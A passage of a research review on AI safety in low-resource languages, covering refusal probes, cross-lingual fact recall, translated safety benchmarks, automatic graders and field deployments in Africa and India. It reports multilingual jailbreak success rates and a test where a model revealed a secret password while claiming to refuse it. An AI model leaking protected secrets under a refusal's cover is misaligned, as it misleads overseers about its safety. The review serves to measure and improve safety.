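| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With local examples, the models' refusal rate rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests and from 9.9 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones. Changing the signal changed what the models did, without retraining, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of averages. Llama got worse without local examples, so a developer could not safely assume that a setting from English and French would work in Khmer.

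The intervention also made the models refuse more harmful prompts that people had written for Indonesia, including ones about local religious and ethnic tensions. Across five varieties of Indonesian and regional languages, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 14.9 to 88.7 percent, and Qwen's from 6.0 to 68.1 percent.

The paper's title is still too strong, because 93.7 percent of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless, which looks more like a failure of recognition. Qwen had the opposite problem, since the classifier caught 83.6 percent of the harmful Amharic prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2 percent, even with the stronger signal.

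Some of the answers counted as Qwen's failures to refuse may not have engaged with the request at all. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and was instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse. People who checked 600 of the grades agreed with 92.5 percent of them, but they used the same definition, so their agreement doesn't show how many answers engaged with the request.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

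Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Even a system that only detects a few alarming words can easily distinguish a request for a dinner recipe from a request for a bomb recipe. Distinguishing "how do I poison the rats in my store?" from "how do I poison the guests in my store?" takes more understanding.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this in September with a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each number in an activation a weight and adds up the results. They trained it only on English and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. In the hard condition, all the prompts came from XSTest, a collection in which harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. The table shows how often the probe ranked a harmful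 prompt above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

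The easy condition reproduces the result of Aziz and colleagues almost exactly. In the hard condition, the probe does little better than guessing in Amharic, so raising the signal for prompts that look harmful would also make the model refuse the shopkeeper who has rats.

However, Balani and Panda changed more than the harmless prompts. The harmful prompts also came from a different collection in each condition, and the probe used a different layer. They also confusingly call the 200 "harmful" XSTest prompts safe requests. This is probably a slip, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, but if the description were accurate, the hard condition would not measure harm.

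Translation errors could explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda used a small version of NLLB, and Nigatu and colleagues had rejected a small NLLB model for Amharic. In the hard condition, a harmful and a harmless prompt may differ by only one word, so a single mistranslation can erase the difference.

To check whether translation errors caused the drops, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them to the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same similarity scores, but Telugu's drop on Qwen was 0.208, compared with 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Translation is therefore less likely to be the main cause in Telugu. The check can't rule it out, because a similarity score barely changes when one important noun is wrong.

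How the tokenizer splits words may also matter. For each English word, Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight tokens in Telugu and about five in Amharic. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this, the amount of text in a language no longer had a statistically significant effect on the drop. But Hindi had a small drop even though it also takes about five tokens per English word. Nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

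### Whether the studies agree

| Study | Languages besides English | Harmless prompts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 13, only Yoruba with very little text | Translated from one English set | Refusal directions are roughly parallel |
| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | A different source for most languages | Under 10% of the English signal remains in most cases |
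| Aziz and colleagues | 22, six of them low-resource | Translated from one English set, easy | Harm remains detectable when refusal fails |
| Balani and Panda | Nine, three of them low-resource | Translated from English sets, easy and hard | Detection weakens when harmless prompts look harmful |

The findings of Aziz and colleagues contradict those of Oppong and colleagues on at least one point. Both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B. In one study, harmful prompts mostly scored higher than harmless ones along the direction, and in the other, literal harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average. The layers were almost the same (15 and 16), so depth probably doesn't explain the difference. One direction came from ten languages and the other from English alone, and the harmful prompts also differed, but the most likely reason is the harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated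 the same ones into every language, which makes their comparison more trustworthy. Running both sets of prompts through the same model would settle the matter with little effort.

The results of Balani and Panda are easier to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. In Amharic, a model can have enough information to distinguish a bomb recipe from a dinner recipe, but not enough to distinguish two similar questions about poison.

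A linear probe can show that an activation contains information if the probe also works on prompts it wasn't trained on. With 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers for each, a probe could almost always fit its training examples perfectly. Even a probe that works on new prompts can't show what the information is about. In Balani and Panda's easy condition, prompt length alone ranked the English prompts correctly 69 percent of the time, so a probe that succeeds there may be partly detecting length.

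A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. Experiments that change the activations are better evidence of that, and of the three 2026 studies, only the one by Aziz and colleagues included them. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. A probe trained on English prompts could fail on Amharic ones even if the model recognised harm in both, and Balani and Panda didn't train a probe on Amharic prompts to check.

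Refusal may also differ from recognising harm. Balani and Panda cite Zhao and others (2025), who found separate directions for the two, so a model can internally represent a prompt as harmless and still refuse it.

Current evidence suggests that these small models usually detect a blatantly harmful request in a low-resource language, but the internal signal is often too weak to trigger a refusal. They are probably worse at detecting subtler harmful requests.

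None of this would have prevented the Hausa error about fiya-fiya, which was a mistake about a fact and not a failure to refuse.

### Working through English

A technique called the logit lens gives a rough view of what a model is computing partway through. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to activations from earlier layers.

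*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) examined the intermediate layers of Meta's Llama 2 models. When a prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur*, the middle layers could point towards the English "flower" before the last ones produced the Chinese character. The paper suggests that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because it learned mostly from English. It doesn't conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

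*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) also found that, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, models first produced something close to English for words that carry meaning, then moved to the target language. None of those languages is low-resource, so it is unclear whether a model given Hausa text would reach the English concept.

Larger models may also rely on English less. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that they have more parts devoted to individual languages and therefore use concepts shared across languages less. If so, a larger model might handle each language better but still fail to use a fact learned in one language when answering in another.

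### Why a fact known in English may not surface

If a model works through concepts close to English, it can fail at several points, and *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports two of them. A prompt in another language may not sufficiently activate the parts of the model that recall the fact for an English prompt, so the model never retrieves the answer. The model may also find the answer in English but fail to produce the right word in the user's language. *PolyFact* (2026) likewise attributes many gaps between languages to failures at these steps, and not necessarily to missing knowledge.

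Models have particular trouble with names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently across languages if they fail to match the names of the people or things involved between those languages. This fits the idea that gpt-oss-20b never connected fiya-fiya to cypermethrin.

It is usually hard to tell whether a model carried a fact over from English or learned it from text in the other language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated the two by controlling the training text. They took a small English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. If that version could recall in Persian that Albert Einstein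 died in Princeton, it almost certainly hadn't learned the fact from Persian text.

Each question had five possible answers, with wrong options close to the right one. The table covers only the facts that each version got right in English:

| Persian training text | Also right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every sentence about the subject removed | 39.9% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% |
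| Complete | 59.7% |
| A similar amount of unrelated text removed | 61.6% |

The last row rules out the possibility that accuracy fell just because the model saw less Persian. The 39.9 percent also includes lucky guesses. A version with no Persian training got 26 percent of all 500 questions right in Persian. If the model guesses at that rate when it can't recall a fact, the share that really carried over is about 19 percent:

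(0.399 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.19

Of the general facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5 percent right in Persian. For facts about Persian subjects, the figure was only 25 percent, though it is based on just 24 facts because the model answered so few correctly in English. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with about 196,000 times for a general one. A market name for a pesticide would probably appear even less often.

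Wrong options that were easy to rule out hid this problem, much as easy harmless prompts did in the refusal tests. When Oji and colleagues picked the wrong options at random, accuracy on the Persian subjects rose to 55.2 percent. A model can use a Persian name to guess that someone was born in Iran if the other options are in Europe, but the name doesn't help if all the options are Iranian cities.

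Oji and colleagues controlled the model's training data, so their study is the clearest evidence here on how facts carry over between languages. But the model is tiny by current standards, and Persian and English use different scripts. Facts may carry over more in larger models, especially between languages that share an alphabet.

Other recent work suggests the problem persists in some form. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found substantial inconsistency between the same model's answers in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), inconsistency has moved to harder tasks as models have improved. The same paper found that answers in lower-resource languages vary more when a question is repeated, so a single wrong answer in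 Hausa may be partly due to chance.

A model may retrieve a fact more easily in one language than in another. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that searching for an answer through several languages improved results for every model it tested. English isn't always the best language to use, since a model might have learned more about a Hausa product from Hausa text than from English text.

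### Only open models

Outsiders can read a model's activations only if its developer releases the weights. The refusal studies therefore cover open models, and nearly all of those in the 2026 work have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fact experiment used a much smaller one. None of these studies shows what happens inside GPT-5.6 or Claude, though their developers could run the same tests privately. The strongest models refused about as often in some low-resource languages as in English, so they may not share the weak signal found in Qwen.

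The model behind the Hausa poison case, gpt-oss-20b, has open weights, so researchers could run the four-way test of names on it and compare the activations. If fiya-fiya produces activations close to those for moringa leaf and far from those for cypermethrin in both languages, the model probably never learned what the name means. If the activations are close to those for cypermethrin and the output still describes a beneficial leaf, the error arises later in the model's computation.

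## Test coverage, translated tests and automatic graders

Outsiders have to judge a commercial model's safety from test results, but for many languages nobody has published any. Where results exist, a bad translation or an unreliable grader can produce a false difference between languages or hide a real one.

### The languages that researchers leave out

Most safety research covers only English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language processing. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", discarded the 28 percent unrelated to language model safety, and recorded which languages the remaining papers studied. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and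 by 83 in 2024.

Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared only about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in long lists. Afrikaans, for example, was in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state that their results were about English, so a reader could easily assume that the results applied to the model in general.

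The search probably missed relevant work, since a paper on mistranslated medical instructions might not use either word. But Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they considered them the most linguistically diverse, so English may dominate even more elsewhere.

The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues looked specifically for safety research on low-resource languages and narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did part of the screening, cutting 242 candidates to 70, and the researchers report that none of the papers it rejected would have been useful. The review lists only three safety tests for African languages. It omits AfriGuard, the collection by Azime and colleagues, so the list is already incomplete. The review also excluded studies not written in English, which could matter for French-speaking Africa.

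Developers may test more languages than academics do, but they don't always publish the results. Yong and colleagues reviewed developers' published reports on 24 leading models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. The other developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a hospital choosing a model for Amharic-speaking patients can't rely on unreported tests.

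That count dates from May 2025, so it doesn't cover the 2026 system cards (the reports that accompany new models) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may disclose more. These three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. To be useful, a system card should give separate results for each language and explain who wrote or translated the prompts and who graded the answers.

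An average over many languages can hide a low score in one of them. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with harmlessness scores from *All Languages Matter* for four models from 2022 and 2023. Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

The averages for two of these models cover different sets of languages. Llama 2 appears to beat Vicuna, with an average of 77.5, but it has no score for Arabic or Bengali. On the eight languages for which both have scores, Vicuna is slightly ahead, with an average of 78.9. A model can therefore rank higher because nobody tested it in the languages where it might do worst.

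### How translation changes a test

Lemofouet and colleagues found that researchers still build most multilingual safety tests by translating existing ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest examples of what can go wrong. It describes a test that government bodies from eight countries and the European Union jointly ran in ten languages.

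A mistranslated test prompt can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the grader reads the translation or the original. One English prompt asked for help forging handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy". If a model answers with tips on copying handwriting, a grader who reads the Malay prompt may see a harmless answer to a harmless question, while one who works from the English original may see help with forgery.

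Translating a test prompt can also cause a false refusal. In another prompt, the model was supposed to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version spelled it "Helo". The model declined because "Helo" isn't an English word.

A test prompt can be translated correctly and still not fit local law. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work. The Cantonese speaker who graded the answers did so from a Canadian point of view. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there would not break the law.

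Proper names can cause problems whether they are kept or translated. The translators had instructions to leave them unchanged, so some Farsi prompts mixed Persian script, which runs from right to left, with Latin letters. When Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions into Hindi for *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, some translation systems turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". Translating *shinkafar bera* just as literally would turn a question about rat poison into one about rice.

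Tests written by native speakers avoid these errors and can include local products, laws and ways of speaking that no English test contains. The Farsi prompts, for instance, were in formal Persian, but speakers might write to a chatbot in informal Persian, which differs substantially.

Some evidence suggests that local writing also makes better training data than translated text. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a content filter for Singapore that got worse when its developers added naively translated examples. But they also cite a 2025 study by Bell and others in which translating messages into English before checking them for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Translation may work for this task because insults can remain recognizable even when much of the other meaning is lost.

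The main scientific drawback of writing prompts directly in each language is that the prompts no longer match across languages, so a model may do worse in Hausa only because the Hausa prompts are harder. Translating the Hausa prompts into English would restore the comparison, although it would bring back some translation errors. Researchers could then report results separately for prompts first written in English and those first written in Hausa.

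Writing tests natively also takes many people. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, built its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from a contest it ran with Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 prompts designed to make models misbehave. The organisers removed invalid entries and near-duplicates. Several language models then scored each remaining prompt on a 20-point scale, which covered whether the target model had really failed, how trivial the attack was and how specific it was to a culture. Each prompt also had to work repeatedly. The final benchmark has 4,216 tests, about one in ten of the prompts submitted.

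Swahili accounts for 33.4 percent of the tests, Hausa for 21.6 percent and Yoruba for 14.1 percent. Amharic has 3.3 percent, or about 140 tests, and Akan slightly fewer. These shares could reflect who entered the contest, but the graders may have influenced them too. If a grader doesn't understand Akan well enough to recognise a harmful answer, the organisers lose a valid test.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often models fail in any of these languages, because the organisers kept only prompts that had already made a model fail. A developer can still use it to check whether a new version resists the same attacks. It probably covers the mistakes models make when answering ordinary questions less well. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7 percent of the tests, but participants were trying to break a model, often through role play or hypothetical scenarios, whereas someone who wants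 to know whether a market product is edible would ask directly.

### The governments' joint exercise

Vij and colleagues had people and an automatic grader judge the same answers, so their exercise is useful for checking automatic graders. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, which covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the Japanese team says the exercise took place in the period up to February 2025.

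The researchers tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and report the results anonymously as Model A and Model B. They describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, but Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion, so either the name or the size given for the Mistral model is probably wrong.

The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which are designed to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The Cantonese and Farsi sets were smaller and contained no jailbreaks, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others.

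Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's to be acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Model A scored above 80 percent in every language and Model B above 60 percent, and scores in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English. Scores were slightly lower in most other languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text.

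Jailbreaks produced the largest gaps. Against one model, they succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Against the other, they succeeded 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English. In the comparison between Korean and English, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 worked only in English.

Both models' overall results in French were within about one point of their English results, but this average hid larger differences. In French, they did 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on requests for private information. The type of attack mattered far more than the language. In French, the models handled over 90 percent of one type safely and only 20 percent of another.

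Many answers were also in the wrong language. One model replied in English to more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts, and another did so for half of the Cantonese ones. Scoring these answers partly measures the model's English, and the answers are little use to someone who reads only Telugu. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, so a model again looked safe because it didn't engage with the prompt.

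A third language model graded all the answers. This is how often it disagreed with the people:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The order doesn't match the amount of text in each language. The grader disagreed with people much more often in Japanese than in Swahili, although Japanese has far more text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, notes that earlier research found graders particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages. The Swahili result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because each country's team did its own human grading and some teams may have been stricter.

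The human grades were also imperfect. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one human grader. The Korean team had four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds. Without a figure for how often two people disagree in each language, it is hard to tell how much of the 18.9 percent in Japanese is due to the automatic grader's errors. The Japanese annotators could also see the automatic grader's verdict before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it.

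Still, some of the grader's mistakes were obvious. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that the password wasn't "Delta012". The grader counted this as a successful refusal. The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it recognised refusals only if they came at the start of the answer.

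The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model to the prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Also flagged by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the grader | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

The grader matched human judgments of acceptability on 95 percent of Model 2's answers but missed almost two thirds of the unacceptable ones. Agreement was high mainly because most answers were acceptable and the grader approved nearly everything. Approving all 400 answers would have produced 92.5 percent agreement. If a paper reports only that its grader agrees with people more than 90 percent of the time, readers can't tell whether the grader detects harmful answers.

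### How a grader can create a language gap

The Japanese grader made both models look safer than they were. A grader that makes different mistakes in different languages can also make a model look safer in one language than in another when it is equally safe in both.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of prompts in both English and a language X. The grader catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers in English but only 60 percent in X. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe answers in English and 15 percent in X, perhaps because it misreads them. For 1,000 answers in each language, these invented rates give:

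| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Safe answers | 900 | 900 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 195 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 13.5% | 19.5% |

The model appears to be 6 points less safe in X, even though the grader misses more of the unsafe answers there. This happens because safe answers are nine times as common as unsafe ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. Fewer than a third of the flagged answers in X are really unsafe, compared with two thirds in English.

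If researchers know both of the grader's error rates, they can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

English: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

Language X: (0.195 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.10

The gap disappears, but the correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the researchers thought the grader's false alarm rate in X was 12 percent instead of 15, they would calculate a true unsafe rate of 15.6 percent. At 18 percent, they would calculate 3.6 percent.

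To measure the automatic grader's false alarm rate to within 3 percentage points, speakers of X would need to check about 540 safe answers. If 10 percent of answers are unsafe, they would have to grade about 600 randomly chosen answers to find that many safe ones. Those 600 grades would be enough to estimate the unsafe rate to within about 2.4 points, so researchers testing a single model in a single language might as well use the human grades alone.

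An automatic grader saves work only if its error rates stay the same across many models. The Japanese counts give some reason to doubt this, because the grader caught 51 percent of Model 1's unacceptable answers and 37 percent of Model 2's. If researchers had applied Model 1's catch rate to Model 2, they would have estimated that 5.4 percent of Model 2's answers were unacceptable, while people found 7.5 percent. Model 2 gave only 30 unacceptable answers, so the difference in catch rates could be due to chance.

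Grader mistakes could explain Luna's 2-point drop on AfriGuard and some of the differences between languages in IndicSafe, where GPT-4o did the labelling. The Yoruba and Pidgin results of Anyanwu and colleagues are more trustworthy in this respect because native speakers scored the answers.

### Detecting false answers

A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer is false without being given the correct answer, which graders of factual tests usually have. A chatbot could therefore use a detector to warn people about doubtful answers. If detectors worked well in languages where models are often wrong, they could prevent some of the harm from those errors.

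Datta and colleagues tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models for the capitals, countries and official languages of places, and gave them multiple-choice exam questions. One type of detector was a small classifier that they trained on the model's activations to separate true answers from false ones. Two others measured how much the model's answers varied when the same question was repeated, since a model that is making something up often gives a different answer each time.

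The classifiers generally worked best. These are the approximate results for capitals with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, calculated from the percentage changes that Datta and colleagues report. The detector's score is how often it rated a false answer as more doubtful than a true one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Language | Correct answers | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 0.80 |
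| German | 74% | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 44% | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 37% | 0.69 |
| Urdu | 31% | 0.71 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detection often suffers several times less than accuracy. In Bengali, accuracy fell by 49 points and the detector's score by only 11. But a useless detector scores 0.5, so this one had only 30 points to lose and lost more than a third of them. Accuracy fell by 57 percent, so detection did hold up better, but the difference is smaller than the drops in points suggest.

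On humanities exam questions with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.51 in Bengali, which is close to guessing. The model answered about 26 percent of the questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Perhaps a model that can barely interpret a question gives no useful signal of when its answer is wrong.

The detectors also needed training examples in the user's language. For the capitals, a similar classifier trained only on English scored 0.82 in English but 0.57 in Bengali and 0.55 in Urdu. Training it on all five languages recovered most of the loss. Detectors are therefore hard to build for languages that lack labelled data.

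Even the test of the detectors relied on an imperfect grader, a program that counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text. Datta and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the program graded more than 95 percent of answers correctly in English but only a little over 88 percent in the other languages. If all of its mistakes in Bengali were correct answers marked wrong because of an unexpected spelling, the Llama model's true accuracy on capitals would be around 49 percent instead of 37. That is still far below its accuracy in English, so the gap is real but may be smaller than reported.

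Bengali and Urdu have much more text than many African languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested another detector in French, Bengali and Amharic and found that it performed better in languages that the underlying models covered better. On one test with Mistral 7B, it scored 96.2 percent in French and 98.4 percent in English. Amharic was the hardest language, but the detector still did clearly better than guessing.

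None of these studies included questions about local products. Inuwa-Dutse reports that gpt-oss-20b failed every time he asked about fiya-fiya, so a detector that flags inconsistent answers would probably have missed this Hausa error.

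## Assistants in use and the people who rely on them

A dangerous answer causes harm only if someone asks the question, believes the answer and acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Tests measure how often a model is wrong, but the amount of harm also depends on the people who use it.

Suppose 10,000 farmers ask about a pesticide and 2 percent of them get a dangerous answer. Of those, 80 percent believe it, half of the believers start to act on it, and in a quarter of these cases a neighbour or adviser steps in. The number who come to harm is:

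10,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 60

If neighbours and advisers caught three quarters of the mistakes, the number would fall to 20 without any change in the model. These figures are invented, and real ones exist for only some of the steps.

### Asking and believing

People already ask such assistants many questions. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, report that PROMPTS, a text-message service on maternal health in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, serves about 350,000 women and receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. FarmerChat, a farming assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, had handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026).

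Users describe emergencies in their own words, which a system may not recognise. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises a panel at which Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from childbirth. In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a system could miss the emergency. The example illustrates the risk but is not a measured result.

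The best evidence on whether users trust the answers comes from farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five assistants that work in Swahili, Hindi and English, built with money from the Gates Foundation. In a survey, over 800 farmers rated how likely they were to recommend the assistant they had used, from 0 to 10. The share who answered 9 or 10 exceeded the share who answered 6 or less by 60 percentage points. For other digital farm services, the gap is usually 26 points in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

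Satisfaction doesn't show that the answers were right, because users can easily judge whether an answer is quick and clear but usually not whether a pesticide dose is correct. The farmer in Anhui who lost his sesame had been satisfied with his app for about a year. A third of the surveyed farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling said so more often. Since 30 percent of the surveyed farmers had some higher education, this difficulty is probably more common among farmers in general.

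Trust also depends on who people think runs the service. PROMPTS operates under the name of the county government, and Dennison and colleagues report that mothers treat it as a trusted public service. When FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, many farmers suspected a scam because the service was free. A government's name probably makes people more willing to believe a service's answers, whether or not they are correct.

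### Acting on wrong advice

Some farmers act on an assistant's advice. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that reads soil sensors and sends advice over WhatsApp. In a trial at two sites, farmers postponed irrigation and corrected soil acidity on its advice. They used the chatbot almost daily, whereas they had largely stopped looking at a dashboard by its second week. The trial lasted 90 days, but the chatbot phase lasted only 15 days at each site, which is too short to show whether farmers would keep using it.

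Other farmers believe the advice but can't follow it. Among farmers in the Kenya and Bihar survey who had not applied it, half said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. Poverty must sometimes also stop people from following bad advice.

Neither study reports how often farmers followed advice that was wrong. The clearest figure comes from clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which added GPT-4o to its medical records system in 2024. Clinicians could click a button to have the model comment on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8 percent). The clinicians followed the harmful advice in 58 percent of those cases, fully in 25 and partly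 in 42. They took up only 22 percent of the beneficial advice.

Inertia could explain much of why clinicians followed bad advice more often than good advice, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice is more persuasive. Following good advice usually meant changing the notes, while following bad advice could mean leaving them alone, and clinicians changed nothing in 62 percent of consultations. An audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved an omission, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen.

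Follow-up reviews found no injuries from the harmful advice. That is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to rule out a risk of injury. If such advice injured 4 percent of patients, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no injuries in 67 cases.

Some of the model's mistakes involved local usage or conditions, even though the notes that Agweyu and colleagues quote are in English. It interpreted "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although lower readings are common at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

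These clinicians had medical training, and Penda Health had warned them that the tool could make mistakes. A comparable figure for members of the public who use a low-resource language is hard to find. It could well be higher than 58 percent, since a mother asking about a seed from the market has less knowledge to check the answer against.

### Someone to check with

The people most likely to need an assistant often have nobody to check its answers. India has fewer than one farm adviser per 750 farmers and Kenya has about one per 1,000, according to figures from 2019 and 2012 that Collis and colleagues cite. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

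Neighbours can also catch a mistake. Farmers in Kenya and Bihar often told others what the assistant had said, which spreads wrong advice but gives more people a chance to object. Neighbours may be excellent at spotting errors about poisons sold in markets, since nearly everyone in Inuwa-Dutse's small survey knew that fiya-fiya and shinkafar bera were toxic. They would probably be less help with antibiotic doses.

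### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

A flawed answer may still be better than what the person would otherwise get, and the strongest evidence for this comes from Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers from Gicumbi, Gakenke, Nyanza and Ngoma districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about the kinds of patients they see. These workers provide basic care with limited training. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for reasons such as missing information or poor sound, which left 5,609 questions. More than 1,100 were about malaria and about 800 were about mothers and newborns.

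Linguists checked the transcripts and their English translations. They left 96 percent of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, compared with 21 percent of those from a system built by Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that ran the data collection. GPT-4o's result is surprising because Bansal and colleagues had tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, and found none usable for Kinyarwanda. The health workers' questions may be easier to translate than pandemic information, or the linguists may have missed some errors in translations that read fluently.

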